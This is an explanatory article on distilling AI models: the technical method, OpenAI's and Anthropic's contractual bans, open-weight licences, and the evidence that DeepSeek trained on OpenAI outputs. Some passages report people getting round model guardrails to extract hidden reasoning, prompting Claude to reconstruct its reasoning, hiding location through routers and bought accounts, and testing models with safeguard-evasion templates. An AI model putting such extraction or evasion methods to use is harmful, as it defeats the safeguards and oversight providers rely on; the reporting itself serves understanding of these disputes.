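# Legal and contractual limits on distilling frontier AI models

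## What is distillation, and what passes from one model to another?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers do this routinely, mostly to turn a large, expensive model into a small, cheap one. The practice has become the subject of a legal and political dispute because a developer can also put questions to a competitor's model and train its own model on the answers. The companies with the strongest models forbid this in their terms of service, the contract a user accepts in order to use a model. Since January 2025, these companies and the US government have accused Chinese developers of doing it anyway, on a large scale.

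The models discussed here are language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one and adds it to the text. It computes these probabilities using its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and see every probability. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen3, publishes the weights for anyone to download. The owner of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights secret and sells access to the model, often through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers.

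### The original method

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). Averaging the predictions of many networks gave better results than any single network, but running them all was too slow and took too much computing power to serve large numbers of users. The three researchers, who worked at Google, wanted one small network that behaved like the whole group.

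They started from the observation that a trained network's output contains more than its answer. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot. The probabilities of the wrong answers contain information about which things resemble each other, and an ordinary label ("BMW") omits it.

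To get at that information, Hinton and colleagues used the last step of the network's computation. The network first produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. A function called the softmax then turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at $T=1$ become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at $T=2$. This matters because many of the informative probabilities are one in a million or less and would otherwise have almost no effect on the student.

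Training then minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its target. Write $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the correct answer. The loss is a weighted sum of two parts:

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)}\log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + (1-\alpha)\Big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\Big)$$

The first part is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, both taken at the high temperature. The second part is ordinary training on the correct answer at temperature 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by giving the second part much less weight. A higher temperature scales the first part's effect on training by $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ offsets this.

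On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training material. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to other digits.

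### When only the text is visible

The same loss applies to a language model, with the next token in place of the picture's label. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) writes it as a sum over the whole vocabulary at each position in the text. Computing it requires the teacher's full list of probabilities and a vocabulary that teacher and student share. A competitor usually has neither the probabilities nor the shared vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most frontier models, the most capable of their time, do not expose their logits. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) makes the same point about closed models that operate web browsers, which therefore have to be distilled through text.

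The outsider sees only the word the teacher samples, not the probability of each possible word. Suppose the text so far is "The boat crossed the", and the teacher gives "river" a probability of 0.7, "lake" 0.2 and "sea" 0.1, while the student starts at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. At temperature 1, training changes each of the student's scores in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. Someone with full access uses the teacher's three probabilities as the targets. The outsider has to use 1 for the sampled word and 0 for the others.

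| What the student's developer sees | Push on "river" | Push on "lake" | Push on "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three probabilities | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| The word "river" (70% of samples) | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| The word "lake" (20% of samples) | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| The word "sea" (10% of samples) | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Average over many samples | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The first and last rows are identical. Sampled text trains the student towards the same probabilities as the full distribution does, but with added noise. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) states this shared target for whole sentences. After ten samples, there is still a 35% chance that "sea" has not appeared. A hundred samples give its probability as 0.1, give or take 0.03, and narrowing that margin to 0.01 takes nine hundred, whereas an insider can read the exact figure after one request.

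The same context rarely recurs in real text, because every new token changes it. The student instead learns by generalising across thousands of roughly similar contexts. The number of outputs an outsider can collect therefore matters a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, lists the number of outputs obtained and the computing power available for training among the factors that affect how capable the student becomes.

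Still, training on text alone works better than the toy case might suggest. Kim and Rush trained machine translation students on a single translation per sentence, one to which the teacher gave a high probability. For German–English, such a translation accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability on average. Yet students trained this way beat students trained on word-by-word probabilities when translating English into German, and roughly matched them between Thai and English.

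At this point distillation has become ordinary supervised fine-tuning, meaning further training on example prompts with good answers, except that a model wrote the answers. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, Lambert therefore distinguishes two senses of the word. The technical sense is Hinton's, in which one model is trained to match another's probabilities. The everyday sense is training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, which is what people mean when they say that Chinese models distil from GPT or Claude.

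### Four uses of a teacher

Developers now use a teacher model for more than its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of such attacks, gives examples of four uses.

The simplest method is to collect answers for supervised fine-tuning. A developer gathers prompts, sends them to the teacher, pairs each with its reply, discards the poor replies and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. According to Lambert's figures, these datasets have grown in both the number of prompts and the tokens per prompt. Stanford's Alpaca dataset (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or about 190 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3 (2025) has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or over 8,000 per prompt.

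Much of that extra length is reasoning, which recent models write out before they answer. This reasoning trace is more useful to a student model than the answer alone because it shows how to reach the answer. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is mainly used in early fine-tuning to teach a student to reason, and he thinks data without the traces would be very hard to train on. Closed providers have stopped returning full traces, so developers use open-weight teachers or try to prompt closed models into writing out their reasoning. Anthropic describes prompts, which it attributes to the Chinese company DeepSeek, that told Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it down step by step. A student can train on this reconstructed reasoning, though it may not match how the model reached the answer.

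A teacher can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student makes many attempts at a problem, something scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A computer can check a sum or run a program automatically, but an essay or a proof needs a judge, and a strong model can fill that role. Grading also lets the student learn from its own mistakes. A student trained only on the teacher's text has never seen them, so after one slip it is writing from a position its training did not cover. Song and Zheng cite a result from robotics-style imitation learning that an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step can, in the worst case, lead to a total error on the order of $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps ($T$ here is not temperature). Feedback on the student's own attempts can reduce that to the order of $\epsilon T$, though Lambert treats the result as more of an analogy for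 language models.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show how grading works through text alone, with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 as the teacher and a small Qwen3 model as the student. For each problem they collect four answers from the teacher and eight attempts by the student. The teacher compares the two groups and writes a rubric of four to twelve criteria, weighted by how much each matters to the gap between them. It then marks every attempt against each criterion, yes or no, without being shown whose attempt it is. The reward is the weighted share of criteria passed:

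$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $v_k$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. One of their examples asks when $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the expression is always odd. One attempt factorised the expression correctly but missed the point about oddness, and earned 17 of 22 points, or 0.77. Another made up a derivation and guessed 337, and earned 5 of 22, or 0.23. When the judge gave a single overall mark instead, the two came out at 0.70 and 0.55, much closer than they deserved. In a separate comparison with an open-weight teacher, this text-only grading even beat training on the teacher's full probabilities on four mathematics benchmarks.

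Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader of this kind. Lambert doubts that it made much difference, arguing that graders in reinforcement learning are messy and that the strongest models cost too much to use at that scale.

The fourth use is writing the tasks themselves. Reinforcement learning requires many problems, and Anthropic says some of the traffic it detected was meant to generate tens of thousands of unique ones. The student may train only on its own attempts at these problems, without any of the teacher's answers. Lambert thinks good prompts are often the hardest ingredient to obtain today, especially those that come with a carefully built environment to work in.

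### What does not pass

None of these methods copies the teacher. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, stresses that a distiller sends prompts to a black box and receives text, without breaking into the developer's systems to download weights or source code. The student imitates only the relation between the teacher's inputs and outputs, so it does not receive the teacher's architecture (the plan of its layers and connections) and can be far smaller and built quite differently. For the same reason, it learns mainly what the prompts covered.

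It is less clear whether safeguards pass from teacher to student. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a student can acquire a teacher's abilities without its safety measures, and Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its protections. Sokhansanj says the effect of distillation on safeguards still needs study.

### Everyday, lawful distillation

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic says that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A developer distilling its own model can use the full method because it has the teacher's weights and can give both models the same vocabulary. Some developers also train several specialist models, in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distil them all into one final model. Lambert cites DeepSeek-V4-Pro as an example.

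Providers have also sold distillation as a service. OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) offered customers a way to store the answers of its large models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and use them to fine-tune the cheaper GPT-4o mini. Both the teacher and student models were OpenAI's, and the work stayed on its platform. OpenAI has since been winding the service down. It set the suite's testing tool to close on 30 November 2026, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs themselves.

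Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a similar service on Bedrock, its platform for renting models from several developers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now generally available* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Amazon's own Nova Premier among the teachers. The customer picks a teacher and a student and supplies prompts, and AWS generates the answers and fine-tunes the student. AWS's *Prerequisites for model distillation* requires the student to be one that Amazon has paired with the chosen teacher, so customers cannot use the service to distill Claude into a model they built elsewhere.

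Finally, a developer can distil from someone else's open model if the licence permits it. The Frontier Model Forum counts this as authorised distillation, alongside distillation within a company, but its definition requires a permissive licence as well as downloadable weights. With the weights, the student's developer can get the full probabilities and complete reasoning traces that a closed API withholds.

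## What do AI companies' terms forbid?

A developer who wants to distill a closed model must first accept its owner's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers own the models' outputs but forbid them to use those outputs to train competing models. The companies differ on what the ban covers, who may become a customer and the possible consequences of a breach.

Individuals who use ChatGPT accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). Businesses and developers, including everyone who uses the API, accept a separate Services Agreement. Anthropic likewise has *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and separate *Commercial Terms of Service*, and its *Usage Policy* applies to both groups. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in such contracts, the latest update to OpenAI's Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, but the table quotes the May 2025 edition.

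| Contract | In force from | Training it bars |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | 1 January 2026 | "models that compete with OpenAI" |
| OpenAI, businesses | 31 May 2025 | "models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", with two exceptions |
| Anthropic, individuals | 8 October 2025 | Competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" |
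| Anthropic, businesses | 17 June 2025, per ConductAtlas | "competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, usage policy for everyone | 12 November 2026, per ConductAtlas | "an AI model" of any kind, unless Anthropic authorises it |

### Any model, or only a competing one?

OpenAI bars using its outputs to develop models only if they compete with its own, but it does not define "compete". ChatGPT answers questions on almost any subject, so many language models could count as competitors under a broad reading. OpenAI explicitly allows businesses to use outputs to train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell those models. Businesses may also use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's models through its own service.

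OpenAI's terms for individuals also forbid extracting output automatically, so collecting thousands of ChatGPT answers with a script breaks them even if the student model would not compete with anything.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Its commercial terms bar customers from using Claude to train competing models, but they also incorporate the usage policy, which bars anyone from training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission. Businesses must comply with both, so the wider ban seems to make the narrower one redundant. The consumer terms can be read as banning the training of all models or only competing ones, because they list training "any" model as an example of developing a competing product.

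Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is unclear about which models customers may train. Anthropic first tells customers that they need written permission to train AI models, then allows them to train models that don't compete with its own, such as tools for sentiment analysis, summarisation or information extraction. It prohibits general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. It also prohibits "Using Outputs as training targets for models". Taken literally, that would rule out the permitted tools too, since a sentiment classifier trained on Claude's labels uses them as its targets. Anthropic probably means to allow narrow tools, but the help page is not the contract, and a cautious customer would ask Anthropic in writing.

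The ambiguity may come from Anthropic having two reasons for the ban. The first is commercial, to stop customers from using Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors, and it supports banning only competing models. The second is that a student model won't have Claude's safeguards and Anthropic can't monitor how people use it. This safety concern could apply to any capable student model.

Google's terms for its Gemini API are closer to OpenAI's. Developers may not use the service to build models that compete with it.

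### How the ban developed

These clauses predate the dispute with Chinese developers. OpenAI (2023) already included the ban on competing models in its terms of 14 March 2023, along with a ban on automated extraction except through the API. That month, Stanford released Alpaca, which was trained on the outputs of an OpenAI model, and limited it to academic research, citing OpenAI's terms as one reason.

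OpenAI has hardly changed its ban on training competing models, but it has revised related terms. By August 2023, its *Business Terms* (2023) had added "model extraction or stealing attacks" to the forms of reverse engineering they forbade. The November 2023 edition included exceptions to the ban on competing models, and a later edition states them in nearly the same form as today's. According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), the company switched to the present agreement on 31 May 2025.

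Anthropic's commercial ban has also been stable. Its March 2024 terms used the same words about "competing AI models" (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic has since banned reselling access without approval. The resale ban is relevant to distillation because a proxy reseller, a business that sells access through accounts that hide the real user, can supply a developer whom Anthropic would refuse. The usage policy now explicitly mentions proxy reselling, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions.

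### Owning an output without being free to use it

OpenAI assigns customers all its "right, title, and interest, if any" in the outputs. ConductAtlas found that this wording was still in the business terms in August 2026. The assignment includes "if any" because OpenAI may have no rights in machine-written text.

Anthropic similarly assigns the customer any rights it has in outputs, but only "Subject to Customer's compliance with these Terms". Read literally, this means a customer who trains a forbidden model may never receive those rights. But the same clause also states, without that condition, that the customer owns its outputs, so it's unclear how much effect the condition has.

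A company can give a customer a text and still restrict what the customer does with it, if the restriction is a promise by the customer and not a limit attached to the text. Similarly, a buyer can own a machine outright and still have promised the seller not to take it apart, but someone who later buys the machine second-hand has made no such promise.

Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues that because users own their outputs, they can publish them as training data under a permissive licence, and OpenAI's restrictions do not bind anyone who downloads the data. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement gives this argument some support. It defines "Output" as responses to the customer's own inputs and expressly excludes responses generated for other users. A company that trains on a stranger's published ChatGPT conversations is therefore not obviously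 using "Output" as its own contract defines it.

The argument is weaker for the person who publishes the data, at least for data from Claude. Anthropic forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to build a competing model, so someone who releases a dataset for that purpose could be in breach even if the people who download it are not. This doesn't settle whether a court would enforce any of these promises.

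### Who may be a customer

Both companies offer their services only in countries they list, and neither lists China. OpenAI's business agreement also excludes anyone on US restricted-party lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled US goods and technology.

A Chinese company can fairly easily get round a rule about location by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere and opening an account there, and Anthropic said that companies were doing this. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, therefore extended the ban to companies controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. That includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such regions.

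A Singapore company that is 60% owned by a Beijing parent would be allowed under a rule based on location, because Singapore is a supported country, but the ownership rule excludes it. A joint venture in which the Beijing company owns exactly half would fall just short of the ownership threshold. Anthropic could still refuse it, because it gives the percentage only as an example of control.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that such companies could advance their own models by distilling Anthropic's. The change could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, which cites the Financial Times. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time a US AI company had limited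 sales to China. That is true only of the ownership test, because companies based in China already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no comparable ownership test.

The government can also override a company's own list. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive. It restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains the suspension to affected businesses.

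### What a breach can cost

An AI company's quickest remedy for a breach is to cut the customer off. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or ban a user it merely suspects of violating its usage policy. OpenAI may suspend a business that breaks its agreement, without notice where reasonably necessary, and may end the contract if the customer doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days. Individuals risk losing their accounts, though OpenAI lets them appeal.

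The two business contracts differ much more on damages. Anthropic's terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. The only exception concerns third-party claims. If a company spent $200,000 on Claude in a year and used the outputs to build a successful competitor, Anthropic could recover at most $200,000, however much business it lost. The limit applies only as far as the law permits, so an arbitrator might set it aside for a deliberate breach, although the terms contain no such exception.

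OpenAI's agreement caps liability at a year's payments, but the cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI can also claim lost profits when a customer breaks the section that contains the training ban. A customer who deliberately distills a model could therefore owe far more under OpenAI's contract than under Anthropic's, at least in theory.

Neither contract requires the customer to delete a model trained in breach, although deletion is arguably the remedy a provider would want most. Both companies can ask a court for an order against the customer, but claims for damages generally go to arbitration.

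Another gap concerns customers who collect outputs, close their accounts and only then begin training. OpenAI's list of clauses that outlast the agreement does not include the training ban. Anthropic's list doesn't name the ban either, but it does cover any provision that must survive to fulfil its essential purpose. Anthropic also forbids accessing its services to build a competitor, so a customer who planned to build one from the start was in breach while the account was open.

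### Open-weight licences

Meta's licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, forbade developers to use the model or its outputs to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and models derived from it. This ban was wider than OpenAI's because it also covered models that did not compete with Meta's.

Meta dropped its restriction on training other models on Llama outputs with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Developers who distribute a model trained this way must begin its name with "Llama". This rule gives Meta credit but doesn't stop developers from competing with it.

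DeepSeek went further in January 2025 by releasing its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard licence that allows almost any use. It expressly permitted developers to distil R1 into other language models, including by using outputs from its API. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one change. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The licence does not limit training on the model's outputs.

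These licences cover the weights. A developer who uses an open-weight model through somebody's hosted service may also have to accept that service's terms.

### Three cases

Suppose a start-up has a closed model write 20,000 replies to customer queries, then fine-tunes a small Qwen3 model on them to run its support desk. If the teacher is GPT, it matters whether the bot competes with OpenAI's products. A bot that only answers questions about one shop's deliveries probably doesn't, but the answer is less clear for one the start-up sells to other businesses. If the teacher is Claude, the start-up should get permission, because the bot generates text and Anthropic's usage policy covers any model. The terms are less restrictive if the student only sorts incoming messages by topic. Anthropic's help page allows content categorisation tools, and OpenAI's exception covers a classifier that the start-up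 keeps to itself. Using GPT or Claude directly to write the replies, without training anything, doesn't breach either company's training ban.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms contain no exception for research or non-commercial work, so they apply to an academic who trains a small model on a closed model's outputs and publishes the weights. The academic can argue that a small experimental model does not compete with OpenAI. That argument is weaker if the model is a general chatbot, since OpenAI sells one, and if its weights are published, since anyone can build on them. Anthropic requires authorisation to train a general-purpose chatbot of any size on its models' outputs. The simplest solution is to use R1 as the teacher, since DeepSeek permits distillation from it.

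The terms are clearest for a laboratory that wants to build a rival general-purpose model. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid it from training on their outputs. If the laboratory is in China, it may not use their services at all, and Anthropic also bars foreign subsidiaries in which the laboratory holds a majority stake. The same laboratory may distil R1 or Kimi K2 freely, and it may distil Llama 3.1 if it accepts Meta's naming rule.

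## Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's models?

The best-known accusation of unauthorised distillation concerns R1, a reasoning model that the Hangzhou-based company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. OpenAI believes that DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. People often merge three claims here. DeepSeek admits the first, that its training data contained text written by OpenAI's models. The second, that DeepSeek collected such text deliberately, is probably true, though the evidence is better for the period after R1's release than for R1 itself. The public evidence for the third, that R1's ability depended on this text, is weak.

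### The accusations

Before DeepSeek's R1, very few models could work through a problem step by step (Fortune, 2025). The best known was OpenAI's o1, which came out as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December. R1 performed about as well, solving 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek also gave away the weights and seemed to have spent very little on training, and the US stock market fell sharply. DeepSeek's researchers submitted their first account of the training, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), on 22 January.

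By the end of the month, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Fitzmaurice reports in *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI's content* that a person close to OpenAI told the newspaper the problem was customers taking outputs off the platform to build their own models. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither OpenAI nor Sacks published the evidence.

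Security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, saw a group withdraw unusually large amounts of data through OpenAI's API and believed the group had ties to DeepSeek, according to Mind Matters' *Did China's DeepSeek Violate OpenAI's Legal Rights?*, which relays other outlets' reports. Even if the researchers were right about who it was, they saw only the withdrawal of data, not what anyone did with it afterwards.

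OpenAI gave more detail to the House Select Committee on China, which published *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) on 16 April. In a passage quoted by CTech, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its models' guardrails to extract their reasoning, which OpenAI hid from users in the case of o1. Industry leaders also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts with US providers, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI thought DeepSeek had most likely used open-source models as well, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

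On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the committee a memo that was mainly about DeepSeek's next model. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI alleged that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI also said it had found networks of unauthorised resellers. It cautiously described the evidence as "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill US models, as quoted in Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models* (2026). Anthropic also accused DeepSeek that month.

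### Did DeepSeek's data contain OpenAI text?

By DeepSeek's own account, its training data included answers generated by OpenAI's models. Its researchers describe the data in the supplementary information to Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper published in Nature in September 2025. They say they trained V3-Base, the model they turned into R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens taken only from ordinary web pages and e-books. But they noticed that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly.

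People have been posting ChatGPT's answers online since late 2022, so any developer that collects web pages in bulk will pick some up. DeepSeek gives no figure, and a "significant number" of answers could still be a tiny share of its training data. A billion tokens of ChatGPT's writing would be less than 0.01% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in that data.

The admission also doesn't show that DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms, which may not bind someone who only copies a ChatGPT answer from a public web page. To support its complaint, OpenAI needs evidence that DeepSeek, or someone acting for it, opened accounts and collected the outputs.

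### Did DeepSeek collect it deliberately?

DeepSeek's researchers write that they "did not intentionally include" OpenAI-generated data in the cooldown, the last phase of pre-training, when developers often concentrate their best data. They also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

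One of these denials covers a phase of pre-training, and the other covers reasoning examples. Neither clearly covers the ordinary answers, such as summaries and translations, that DeepSeek used in supervised fine-tuning.

DeepSeek describes the sources of R1's fine-tuning set, which had about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning examples written by an earlier version of R1 and filtered by DeepSeek for correctness. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing and factual questions, and some came from the fine-tuning data for V3, DeepSeek's general chat model. The V3 technical report attributes that data to DeepSeek's own models, with human checks. In written testimony to the House committee, Mahmood pointed out that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1. That is correct if "external" means data from outside R1, but DeepSeek names its own models and human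 annotators as the main sources.

Outsiders can't check this account because DeepSeek hasn't released the data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* faults the Nature paper for this. DeepSeek's researchers write that they prompted "an LLM" to rewrite examples but don't name it, although they name V3 for similar work in the next paragraph. DeepSeek also obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers, according to its statements in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. A supplier's staff could have used ChatGPT to write answers without DeepSeek asking them to.

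The evidence against DeepSeek is suspicious account activity, which is less conclusive than it looks. OpenAI doesn't serve China, so a DeepSeek engineer would have to hide their location to use GPT for any purpose, including comparing it with their own model. DeepSeek's researchers made such comparisons for the Nature paper, testing o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a long list of questions, some of them combined with 2,232 templates for getting round a model's safeguards. To a provider, this testing would look like automated bulk collection by someone trying to defeat its guardrails.

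Testing wouldn't easily explain OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek was extracting reasoning, though, because reasoning is more useful for training than for comparing scores. Anthropic and OpenAI also made similar allegations about separate services. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. She directs a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. But her testimony relies largely on the American companies' own reports, so it is an informed reading of the same evidence rather than a separate source.

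It seems more likely than not that DeepSeek deliberately collected OpenAI outputs for training at some point. It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek used any of them to train the version of R1 released in January 2025. The February 2026 memo describes later conduct, and the reports from early 2025 rely on logs that OpenAI and Microsoft have kept private. Fortune pointed out at the time that OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without seeing its internal data.

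### Did R1's ability depend on it?

The main evidence against this is an earlier model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek made it from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote a group of answers, and a program gave each one a reward $r_i$, mostly by checking whether the final answer was correct. DeepSeek then compared each reward with the rest of the group:

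$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the right ones and less likely to produce attempts like the wrong ones, without any teacher.

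R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. The finished R1, which was also trained on the fine-tuning data, scored only 1.9 points higher. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, any OpenAI outputs in the fine-tuning data could have added very little to R1's math performance.

One objection is that OpenAI's models may have contributed before reinforcement learning began. V3-Base's training data included their answers from the web, and reinforcement learning may have brought out reasoning patterns that V3-Base learned from those answers. DeepSeek's researchers themselves say that V3-Base's mathematical and programming data contained a large amount of reasoning.

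To test whether its method depended on o1's outputs, DeepSeek repeated it on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, a month before o1, which therefore could not have learned from o1. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and 18.1% of the 2025 problems, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. So the method works without any text from o1. The experiment doesn't show that the method would have raised a large model's score to 77.9%, and Alibaba's model may have seen text from older OpenAI models.

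All of this comes from DeepSeek, but other laboratories have since tried to replicate its training method. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI examples, but he thought the replication attempts showed that DeepSeek probably hadn't needed them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

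OpenAI's models could have had more influence on R1's general behaviour as an assistant. R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed English with Chinese and often failed to follow instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, R1-Zero won 24.7% of the time and the finished R1 won 87.6%. The improvement came from the later stages of training, which included the 200,000 general examples. Good ChatGPT answers would have been useful in those examples, which are also the part of the data that DeepSeek's denials cover least clearly. But the round of fine-tuning that included them raised the score by only 6.3 points, from 55.8% to 62.1%, while the reinforcement learning that followed added 25.5. Nobody has shown publicly that the examples included OpenAI's outputs.

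### The US agencies' list of models

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a much more specific accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Some of these models did not exist by mid-2025, and most came out after the original R1. The table shows the models whose dates are clear alongside DeepSeek's main releases.

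| Date | US models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek's releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 (26 December 2024) |
| 20 January 2025 | | R1 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| 24 March 2025 | | V3 update |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | |
| 28 May 2025 | | R1 update |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | |
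| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | |
| 21 August 2025 | | V3.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | | V3.2 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match any OpenAI product name. The agencies may mean GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, or the first may be GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024. At most three of the twelve models were available when DeepSeek released R1.

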